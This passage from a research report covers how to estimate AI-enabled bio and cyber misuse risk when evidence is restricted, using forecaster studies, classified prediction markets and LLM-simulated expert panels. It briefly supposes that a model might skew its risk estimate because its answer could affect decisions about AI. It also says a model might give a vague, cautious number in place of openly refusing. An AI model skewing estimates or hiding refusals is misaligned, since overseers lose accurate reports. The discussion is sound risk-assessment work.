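The line gives risks of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. On this reading, a risk of 0.2% would remain even if no novice could do the work, because trained biologists, states or laboratory accidents could still cause an outbreak. The rest of the risk would rise in proportion to novices' success. This is only one interpretation of the group's answers, and individual forecasters may not hold exactly this view.

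Two of the forecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, yet the forecast risk was 0.7% in a hypothetical where 25% succeeded. Forecasters may have cared more about a fivefold gap between the groups than about the success rate, or they may not have connected the two questions.

The forecasters' estimates under the hypothetical results converged in the second survey, but the survey cannot separate the effect of learning the trial's result from the effect of seeing each other's predictions.

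### What harmless tasks leave out

Nobody needed restricted detail to make or score these predictions. The participants used low-risk materials, and Hong and colleagues designed the tasks so that they did not form one continuous procedure. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the study before authorising publication. The researchers could then publish the goals, success criteria and results. The participants' conversations with unfiltered AI models probably need more careful handling than the tasks themselves.

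The same precautions make the trial less like an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the virus they made is generally simpler to produce than influenza. Most forecasters thought success at these tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus, but the trial did not test that.

The trial tested only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that researchers should measure uplift separately for different kinds of attacker, because an organised group can pool skills and an insider can get around security checks. A small gain could matter more to a well-equipped group than a large gain does to someone working alone.

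This also limits what the trial can show about forecasters. Virologists might be better than superforecasters at judging whether someone who can make a harmless virus could make a dangerous one. That judgement is closer to the risk governments care about, and researchers cannot safely test it with a similar trial.

Biosecurity specialists also disagree about how reassuring the novices' failures are. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn their colleagues against relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Newer AI models could quickly change the result if the novices failed because of bad advice, but improved written advice might change little if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

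### Would newer models change the result?

The AI models were part of the problem. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations by researchers at SecureBio and RAND. For one task, the original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned the work correctly, but the new analysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues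 found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and they suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. But they did not test the newer models with novices, so they could not measure how much the better advice would help.

Written tests cannot settle this either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based biology problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such figures directly with laboratory results.

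No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have reported results yet. Active Site has committed to repeating its study. Reflection, an AI developer, is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Such trials are slow compared with the development of AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading AI models came out during the trial. METR proposes running perhaps two trials a year and using their results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model.

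Organisers could use the same approach to score forecasters on cyber risks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned, describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. SaferAI's researchers had hoped to register predictions before studies of this kind.

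The Forecasting Research Institute already has biology predictions to compare with the next results. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one successful participant in a group of 77. These forecasters now agree closely, but their estimate could be too low if AI advice improves.

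## Forecasts made with classified information

The laboratory trial could not show what restricted detail adds to a forecast, because its forecasters did not need any. US intelligence analysts provide a partial test. They can read intercepted messages and other secret material, and for a time some of them forecast the same world events as people outside government.

### The classified prediction market

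Between 2010 and 2020, the intelligence community sponsored two ways of pooling forecasts, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022). One was an algorithm for combining survey answers, and the other was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) describes the market as having thousands of participants, several hundred of them regular.

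In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. This market used points instead of money, and its software set prices by a logarithmic rule. Under such a rule, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *r* gains this many points, where *b* sets the size of the stakes:

*b* × ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens

*b* × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not

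If *b* is 100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 70% gains about 34 points if the event happens and loses about 51 if it doesn't. A trader who believes 70% expects to gain about 8 points, and would expect less from moving the price to any other value. The rule rewards honest forecasts but does not make anyone trade. When few people look at a question, the price largely reflects the last trader's opinion. Secrecy makes this more likely because it limits who can take part, as Christian Ruhl pointed out in a comment on *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the research.

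### Outsiders on the same questions

The Good Judgment Project recruited forecasters from outside the agencies for a four-year tournament run by IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. Seth Goldstein, a programme manager there, and his colleagues compared the project with the classified market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. They report an average Brier score of 0.15 for the project's most accurate method and 0.23 for the market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler put the difference at 34.7%, but they work for the company Good Judgment and so have an interest in the result.

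That method, called All Surveys Logit, did much more than average people's answers. It took the latest forecasts from selected participants and gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more favourable results on psychological tests. It then "extremized" the combined forecast, which means pushing it towards 0 or 100%. A common way to do this is to raise the odds to a power *a*:

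new odds = (old odds)^*a*

If the combined forecast is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and *a* = 2 changes them to 49 to 9, or about 84%. The adjustment is meant for people who each hold different evidence for an event, since together they should be more confident than any one of them. If they all have the same evidence, it makes them overconfident. It would be especially risky in forecasts of catastrophes, because it turns 1% into about 0.01%.

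Goldstein and his colleagues picked this method after seeing how about 20 methods had performed. That favours the project, because the best of 20 will owe something to luck. They replied that several of the other methods performed within 2% of it.

The scoring may also have helped the project. The researchers scored each forecast daily and averaged the scores over the days a question stayed open. For a question about whether something will happen within 100 days, the first day's forecast determines the entire score if it happens that day, but only 1% of the score if it never happens. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by starting with a probability higher than they believe. Technicalities and colleagues note that the project rewarded its survey forecasters by this measure, whereas the classified market used a rule without this flaw.

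The project also ran an open prediction market, which was about as accurate as the classified one. A simple average of the project's forecasters was notably less accurate than the classified market. So whether outsiders beat, matched or trailed the analysts depended on how the organisers combined the outsiders' forecasts. Nobody applied the best formula to the analysts' forecasts, so much of the 34.7% difference may come from the formula.

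The popular version of this result is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. It goes back at least to a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know what data he had seen, and they acknowledge that the winning method drew on both superforecasters and ordinary participants. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reproduces the more careful claim that the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent.

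Comparing the two markets comes closest to testing the effect of secrecy itself, since both used the same kind of pricing. The analysts could read secret reports as well as everything the outsiders could, but did not forecast noticeably better. They may have traded outside their specialities or treated the market as a break from work. They may also have trusted secret reports too much. Ruhl cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret, an effect researchers call the secrecy heuristic.

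### What readers gained from secret reports

Stastny and Lehner compared the classified market with the agencies' usual written reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 sensitive reports, each produced jointly by several respected analysts, and posted them as questions on the market. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", so five other experienced analysts read them and judged what probabilities they implied.

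On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points from the outcome, and the probabilities the readers inferred from the reports were 42 points from it. Fresher news explains little of the market's advantage, since the reports' error was still 39 points after the readers adjusted the forecasts for recent events.

However, the readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their interpretations differed by 50 points or more. In *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, Mandel (2019) showed that readers who forecast well themselves also extracted accurate forecasts from the reports, so the results partly reflected the forecasting skill of the five readers. Their own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, averaged a Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188. He concluded that the market's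 advantage over the reports remained unproven.

The same data measure more directly what restricted material adds, because each reader forecast the event before and after reading. By Mandel's figures, their average Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.150. Stastny and Lehner counted 113 forecasts that became more accurate and 91 that became less accurate, a difference that chance could explain. Thinking about a question a second time may also improve a forecast, even without new information. At most, this is weak evidence of a modest benefit for people who already had access to other classified information.

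Some of the benefit seems to have come from the reports' reasoning. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and 32 of these revisions improved the forecast. One reader began at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. If a study released only the probabilities from a closed panel, readers could not use the panel's evidence against its conclusion in this way.

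### How well calibrated are intelligence analysts?

Stastny and Lehner also sorted the forecasts into five ranges and counted how many of the events happened:

| Forecast | Reports: questions | Reports: happened | Market: questions | Market: happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
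| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Both sources were poorly calibrated and mostly overestimated how likely events were. The calibration index is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in each forecast range, weighted by the number of questions in the range. A perfect score is 0. The market scored 0.047 and the reports 0.097, which correspond to typical gaps of about 22 and 31 percentage points.

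Canadian analysts did much better. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) applied standard accuracy measures to a sample of 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. The forecasts were very well calibrated, with a calibration index of 0.016, which means that forecast probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points. The analysts also distinguished well between events that happened and events that did not, and senior analysts did this better than junior ones.

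A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them as probabilities. Calibration was again very good, but the analysts were underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. The study found no evidence that they did well mainly because their topics were easy.

The Canadian results show that people with access to classified information can be well calibrated, but not that the access made them so, because no one without it answered the same questions. Stastny and Lehner suspect their own questions were unusually hard, which could explain the difference between the two countries' results, though they say there is no obvious explanation.

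### When a secret would change the forecast

The results from these studies may not carry over to dangerous technology. The market's questions were settled within months and concerned events that newspapers cover, such as fighting between armed groups. A secret report might add little to that coverage. But a forecast of whether an attacker could complete a technical step may depend on the result of one unpublished test, and if nobody attempts the attack, the public may never learn whether the forecast was right.

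Undisclosed information improves a forecast more when it would move the probability further. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a probability *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 30%. If a secret report on a political question would move that forecast to either 25% or 35%, with equal chance, the expected score falls to 0.2075, an improvement of about 1%. If an unpublished laboratory result would move a technical forecast from 30% to either 5% or 55%, again with equal chance, the expected score falls to 0.1475, an improvement of about 30%.

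A comparison on 139 questions could not detect the first improvement. In Mandel's data, the market's scores varied between forecasts by about 0.2, so an average over that many questions would be uncertain by about 0.017, seven times the size of the improvement. The two markets could therefore have scored nearly the same even if secrets helped slightly, and the result is little evidence about questions on which secrets would help a lot.

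Organisers can use this reasoning to decide what to restrict and whom to ask. Before giving anyone a dangerous document, they can ask a cleared specialist how far each plausible finding in it would move the estimate. If every finding would leave the estimate between, say, 25% and 35%, the wider panel can do without the document. The superforecasters who beat virologists at predicting novices' laboratory results did not need such a document, but forecasters judging whether a particular pathogen could be modified might need one.

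### The bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

A presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess the threat from biological weapons regularly, and the department completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006. Unlike the market's forecasts, most of the assessment's estimates would never be checked against an outcome.

The department used an event tree, a diagram that starts with one event and branches at each later step. For bioterrorism, the branches can represent which group attacks, what it uses, whether the authorities stop it and how well hospitals respond. Each route through the tree is one possible attack. Its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The total risk is:

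risk = Σ (probability of a route × harm at its end)

When records don't provide a probability, analysts ask experts to estimate it. A public health specialist might judge how quickly doctors would recognise an outbreak, while an intelligence analyst might judge what a group would choose to do. If the experts give ranges instead of single figures, analysts can combine the ranges by simulation, as SaferAI did.

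A probability tree with ten steps and three branches at each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes. If every probability could depend on all the earlier steps, experts would have to supply almost as many numbers. Analysts have to assume that many steps don't affect each other, or fill in the gaps with models, so the result can look very detailed while depending on a few guesses.

The department asked the National Academies to review the assessment. The resulting review was the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its published summary describes mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results", probability models that were needlessly complicated, and far more detail than the data could support. It also questions how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour.

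### An attacker who changes plans

An event tree works well for valve failures because a valve does not respond when engineers install a spare. Terrorists can adapt to defences, so the probability that they will choose a particular weapon may change when a government prepares for it.

Suppose an attacker can use weapon A, which would kill 1,000 people, or weapon B, which would kill 600. Experts give an 80% chance that the attacker will choose A. The government can buy a treatment that would reduce the deaths from A to 100. The expected deaths from an attack are:

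| Assumption about the attacker | Without treatment | With treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps choosing A 80% of the time | 920 | 200 | 78% |
| Always chooses the deadlier weapon | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |
| Chooses A 40% of the time once the treatment exists | 920 | 400 | 57% |

Keeping the probabilities fixed, as in the first row, is a mistake. It makes the treatment look almost twice as effective as it would be against an attacker who always chooses the deadlier weapon. A government that made this mistake might also put all its money into A and none into B.

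In the second row, the attacker is an opponent in a game who knows the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. Real groups may not know what a government has stockpiled, may lack the skill for B, or may have other aims. An analyst who assumes a perfect opponent is still making a judgement about human behaviour, without asking anyone who has studied the group.

This is a reason to keep expert probabilities in the tree. A defender who does not know what an attacker will choose can express that uncertainty as a probability, as long as the experts give a new one for each defence under consideration, as in the third row. This adds work, because three defences that a government could adopt or not make eight combinations, and experts might need to reconsider several steps for each. Adaptation can be limited to the few choices that defenders' plans are likely to influence.

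Safeguards on AI models raise the same problem. If one developer blocks dangerous requests, an attacker may switch to another company's model or one that anyone can download. An expert estimating the safeguard's effect needs to know which alternatives to assume. Otherwise, the estimate may resemble the first row.

### Checking work that few people can see

The department had reasons for secrecy, since a ranking of biological weapons by expected deaths would be a very serious attention hazard. But the mistakes in its mathematics had nothing to do with any pathogen, and a statistician could have found some of them from the formulas alone.

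The review shows that outsiders can criticise such work at length in public, but the process can be slow. The Department of Homeland Security (2008) says it received a draft in January 2008 for a formal security review. The final version was due out on 26 September, more than two and a half years after the department had finished the assessment and in the year the next one was due. The security review also meant that the department took part in checking what the committee could publish in criticism of the department's own work. Giving that task to an office with no stake in the assessment would remove the conflict of interest.

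The Department of Homeland Security wrote a technical response, with attachments that list outside risk specialists from several universities. In a statement, it also promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, but that wording let the department decide which ones qualified. If it had published which recommendations it accepted and rejected, and why, readers could have judged the next edition without seeing its contents.

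The names of outside reviewers reassure readers only if readers know what the reviewers did. Reviewers with security clearance should be independent of the study's organisers, recalculate the results and be free to publish a disagreement, even if they must leave out the evidence for it. The organisers can publish the method with invented numbers and neutral labels such as "weapon A", so that people without clearance can test the arithmetic. If revealing the order of the steps would itself be dangerous, they can instead publish the formulas and an example from a harmless subject.

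Neither kind of review measures the accuracy of the experts' probabilities, which requires scoring them against outcomes. Intelligence agencies have been slow to adopt scoring. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that the US agencies do not systematically score their estimates, and argue that most of the objections to doing so are unfounded. Analysts would first have to state their probabilities as numbers, because readers in Stastny and Lehner's study interpreted the reports so differently. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends explicit percentages so that estimates can be scored.

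Forecasts made with classified information can be scored without revealing secrets. Traders in the classified market could read secret reports, but its questions were settled mainly with reporting from the BBC, Reuters and *The Economist*. A closed panel on AI-enabled misuse could likewise answer harmless seed questions and publish its scores.

Perry World House also recommends running a classified platform alongside an unclassified one, and pooling forecasts by formula instead of using a market. Organisers could avoid the main flaw in the comparison with the Good Judgment Project by asking both groups the same harmless questions and combining the answers in the same way. They would still need technical questions on which the classified group has relevant secrets, because equal accuracy on elections and border clashes would not show whether those secrets help.

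## Panels of language models in place of human experts

SaferAI asked 43 security experts to take part in its ransomware study, and nine agreed. Experts who could also pass a security check would be even harder to find. Some researchers have therefore tried using language models as the experts. This could also mean that fewer people see restricted detail, provided the organisers control the computers that run the model.

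### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, automated a whole Delphi survey. They gave one language model five roles, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. The model answered in each role from the same evidence, then acted as mediator and summarised the answers for a second round. Lorenz and Fritz averaged the final answers.

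A later version of their paper includes a rerun of SaferAI's ransomware study. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the rerun took 11 minutes and cost about $11, whereas Barrett and colleagues say the process takes human experts weeks or months. Organisers can also repeat a simulated study as often as they like, changing one piece of evidence at a time. They can start a new conversation for every question so that one answer doesn't influence the next, as it can with human experts, who remember their earlier answers.

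### Predicting benchmark results

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on questions with known answers, because nobody can check an estimated chance that an attack will succeed. They used the published success rates of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (which tests whether a system can trigger known flaws in open-source software). They hid one result at a time, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the systems, and asked it to estimate the missing figure.

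The test used GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the February 2026 version, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. On BountyBench, guessing the average for the same type of task gave a correlation of 0.79.

A high correlation does not show that the estimates are close to the true rates. If the true rates were 10%, 20% and 30% and a panel answered 20%, 40% and 60%, the correlation would be 1. The later version also gives the average error on Cybench, which was under five percentage points for both models.

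Lorenz and Fritz then removed the names and descriptions, leaving only the numbers:

| Benchmark | Correlation with numbers only | Correlation with full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Near zero or negative | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| CyberGym | About 0.5 to 0.7 | Above 0.94 |
| BountyBench | About 0.82 | 0.92 to 0.94 |

Adding evidence improved the predictions on all three benchmarks, though least on BountyBench, where the panel could see each system's results on other types of task. The models do not seem to have simply memorized the answers, since their average error was 13 to 19 points when Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench results without supplying any others.

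The panel could still give plausible reasoning for an inaccurate estimate. One simulated expert estimated GPT-4o's Cybench score at about 30% because it ranked GPT-4o below two Claude models and above o3-mini, which had scored 22.5%. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's December 2025 study.

Benchmark results are easy to check because they already exist and anyone can run the test again. They are also easier to predict than attacks, because the panel could compare the scores of up to 15 similar systems, and no such list exists for attempts to release a pathogen. Lorenz and Fritz accept this gap and treat passing the test as necessary for a reliable estimator, but not as proof that a panel is reliable. The test is also little help in judging how well a panel estimates small probabilities. Cybench and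 BountyBench rates come from 40 tasks and move in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which is too coarse to test whether a panel can distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot study of malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This does not show that GPT-5.1 was right, though Lorenz and Fritz present it as encouraging. The human groups had split over whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks, and because GPT-5.1's panel was so close to group A, it must have been at least 11.6 points from group B on average. Group A also had only three people for the harder puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates, which differed from group A's by an average of 12.8 points.

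The two models diverged much more when they repeated the ransomware study. These are the median answers for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the medians gives about 8,400 attempts a year with GPT-5.1 and 157,500 with Claude Opus 4.1, or about 19 times as many. The human medians give 12,000. Both models' written reasons included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, so they do not explain the difference. An organiser who had run only one of the models would not have known how much the estimate depended on the choice of model.

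The same study shows how a second round can make a simulated panel worse. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. SaferAI wanted estimates of the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. The fifth expert in the Claude panel understood the question and answered $575,000 for the easiest task. After reading that most of the panel had given far lower answers, it cut its own to $275,000, explaining that it "was an outlier on the high side".

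GPT-5.1's fifth simulated expert kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the ransom with the chance of payment. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every simulated expert in both panels gave a first estimate within 6% of $550,000. The human experts had understood the original wording, but a simulated trial run would still have shown the organisers that it was ambiguous. Such a run, costing a few dollars, might also catch some misreadings like those that spoiled two experts' answers in SaferAI's pilot.

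The reasons given with a final answer would not always show an organiser what had gone wrong. Claude's calculation of the $165,000 appeared only in the intermediate reasoning it produced before its final answer, so an organiser who kept only the final reasons would lose the best evidence of the mistake.

### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI had already used simulated experts to fill in eight of its nine risk models. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they used language models because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk. The December study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five roles. The researchers tried a second round, but it made little difference to the quality of the estimates, so they used only one round. A human security expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

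Barrett and colleagues compared the simulated and human panels on the ransomware model. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

Those differences multiply in the estimate of total damage. If a simulated panel's figures for the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack are each half the human panel's, its estimate will be an eighth as large, even if the two panels agree on every probability. This helps explain why the human panel's estimated increase in risk was sometimes over ten times the simulated panel's.

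The simulated estimates were also closer together than the human ones. As the assumed AI system became more capable, the human panel gave more weight to very high damage, as expected for systems nobody had seen. The simulated panel did not, and it was least uncertain about the AI that existed at the time. A government that relied on the simulated panel would probably underestimate how bad the worst years could be.

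Simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from a system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task was, or may have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than they had. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have made them feel obliged to raise their estimates for each harder task.

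Simulated panels can give higher or lower estimates than people. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower figures for quantities than the human panel, while in Lorenz and Fritz's study, Claude Opus 4.1 put the number of attackers almost six times as high. The studies used different instructions and models, so organisers cannot apply a standard correction for the error. The studies are also not fully independent, because Fritz co-authored both.

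### Five roles, one source of knowledge

Five human experts have read different things and worked in different places, so they are likely to make some different mistakes. Five roles played by one model draw on the same training data. If the errors of *k* experts have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

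Five experts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent experts. With a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to 1.1, and adding a thousand more simulated experts would barely change that. A narrow range of answers from a simulated panel may therefore show only that the model gives similar answers to similar questions.

Lorenz and Fritz tested how much the roles mattered by replacing the five security specialist roles with five identical superforecaster roles. Average estimates in the malware study changed by 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. They conclude that the Delphi procedure matters more than the roles, but their test kept the procedure in place, and SaferAI found little benefit from a second round. A simpler explanation is that the estimate depends mostly on the underlying model, whatever role it is given.

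In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared models with six people who monitor company networks for attacks. The models were told to play people with the same jobs and backgrounds. Their answers were consistent but again lacked variety, differing less than the professionals' answers and clustering around the middle of the scale. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using models to test questionnaires and suggest hypotheses, but not to replace experts. They used older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

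Using models from several companies helps a little. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, described below, averaging seven models' forecasts barely improved on a typical model's because the forecasts were so similar. But a mixed panel can also reveal large disagreements, as it did with the ransomware estimates.

Jackson and colleagues raise a different objection, that AI systems would be judging the danger of similarly built systems. A capable model might recognise that its answer could affect decisions about AI and adjust the answer accordingly. They also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even where the two are equally accurate.

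### How accurately models forecast

Forecasting tests are a more direct check because their questions have outcomes. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects published Brier scores, where lower is better, from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasts of real events. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when given a human crowd's forecast. Those scores date from 2024, and models have improved a lot since.

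According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), language models in later studies came closer to superforecasters but did not match them. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Nel, in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most did worse than a forecaster who always gave the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen.

Models have done better on football. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports forecasts for 104 matches, each with three possible results. The Brier score used there adds the squared errors for all three, so giving each result a one-in-three chance would score 0.667. Forecasts made by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview two hours before kick-off scored 0.497, and bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. The models could use outside information, so they may have benefited from other people's forecasts. Averaging the seven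 models' forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047.

None of these results shows how well models forecast rare catastrophes, which happen too seldom for anyone to score the forecasts. Jackson and colleagues point out that ForecastBench has not yet focused on the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Organisers could add harmless technical questions of that kind, but only if the answers appeared after the model's training ended. Comparisons with human panels also need human estimates that appeared after training ended, because newer models may have read SaferAI's published estimates.

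### Refusals and restricted detail

Developers train many models to refuse requests about weapons, and refusals can bias a panel's average. Suppose five simulated experts would estimate a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 14%, for an average of 6%. If the model refuses to produce the dangerous reasoning behind the two highest estimates, the average falls to 2%. A model may also avoid a dangerous subject by giving a vague reason and a cautious number instead of openly refusing. Organisers should report how many requests the model refused and for which questions, and should not treat a refusal as a low estimate.

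A version of the model without these restrictions might answer more fully, but it could help anyone who gained access to it. Organisers would therefore have to protect the model as carefully as the documents they gave it.

Restricted detail in a prompt reaches whoever runs the model, and copies may remain in logs that engineers, contractors or intruders could read. Lorenz and Fritz ran their main experiments through OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial services. That was reasonable for public benchmarks, but sending a dossier on a dangerous laboratory step the same way would disclose it outside the vetted panel, even if the company promised not to train on the data.

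The vetted panel's security rules therefore have to cover the computer and its administrators too. The organisers should name and check everyone who can read the prompts or logs, disconnect the computer from outside networks, and store or destroy the logs as they would the panel's written record. They should also restrict access to the answers until a vetted person has reviewed them, because the reasons given in the answers may repeat the dangerous detail.

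Running the panel on an isolated computer does not necessarily make its estimates much worse. The later version of *Scalable Delphi* also tests models that anyone can download, which can run on such a computer. On Cybench, Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.1's Brier score of 0.146, and GLM-5 scored 0.147. Llama 4 Maverick did worse, at 0.170. It is unknown whether Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 would do as well on weapons questions.

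Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that attackers could use their method to find promising targets, but consider the risk minimal because it produces only probabilities and their benchmarks were already public. Both reasons are weaker when the evidence is secret. One advantage of a simulated panel is that organisers can remove each document in turn and see how far the estimate moves, which would help them decide which documents the open panel can do without. But the results would also rank the documents by how much each one helps an attacker, so the results need at least as much protection as the documents.

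## Using a vetted panel and an open panel together

Whether people or language models make the estimates, somebody has to read any restricted detail that the estimates depend on. But many questions in a risk model do not depend on it. A specialist in terrorism can judge how often small groups will attempt an attack without knowing how any attack works. Organisers can therefore divide the questions between two panels. A small vetted panel reads the restricted detail and estimates answers only to the questions that need it. An open panel estimates the rest from publishable material, and the organisers combine the two sets of estimates.

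No published study appears to have used the whole procedure for AI-enabled misuse, although organisations have used most of its steps separately:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Review the question list for hazards | In use: the Forecasting Research Institute kept four questions out of its 2022 debates |
| 2. Assign each factor to a panel | Proposal |
| 3. Vet the experts and limit what each may read | In use for classified work and hazardous data |
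| 4. Keep restricted detail in a controlled setting | In use for classified work |
| 5. Collect private estimates | Routine in IDEA and SHELF |
| 6. Hold a moderated discussion | Routine in IDEA and SHELF |
| 7. Write each rationale in two versions | Proposal |
| 8. Review everything before release | In use: an advisory board assessed Active Site's laboratory trial before publication |
| 9. Have a cleared outsider audit the work | Partly in use: an outside committee reviewed the US bioterrorism assessment of 2006 |

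### Sorting the questions

Two or three people who will sit on neither panel should read the draft questions before any expert does. They can borrow the categories that AI companies use to decide how much to disclose about their biological safety tests. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sorts this information into three tiers. Companies can generally publish the research question, broad method, participants' background, main findings and limitations. They should share fully specified threat models and detailed interpretations of results only with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. They should share details of specific weaknesses in a model only with the people responsible for fixing them.

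Under these tiers, a question about the number of attempts per year can be public, while a question that spells out the stages of one attack is part of a threat model. Frontier Model Forum also warns that the right tier can depend on the result, since even a general finding may confirm a specific threat. Reviewers can prepare for this by imagining a very low and a very high answer to each question. If they could not publish one of the two, the question should go to the vetted panel from the start, because withholding an answer only after seeing it would reveal that it was alarming.

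A factor should also go to the vetted panel if a cleared specialist thinks restricted detail could substantially change the estimate. All other factors go to the open panel, which is larger and easier to check.

Both panels need the same definition of where one panel's factor ends and the other's begins. For example, the vetted panel might count an attacker as successful once a weapon exists, while the open panel estimates the harm from a weapon that an attacker has used. If only half of the attackers who have a weapon use it, the combined estimate will be twice what it should be. The open panel has to read this definition, so the organisers must write it in publishable terms.

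### Inside the closed room

Vetting establishes who the experts are, who employs them and whether they have a stake in the answer. Under need-to-know access, an expert who judges one factor reads only the file on that factor, which limits how much any one person could leak. But most members then cannot spot contradictions between files, so the facilitator and the auditor need to read every file.

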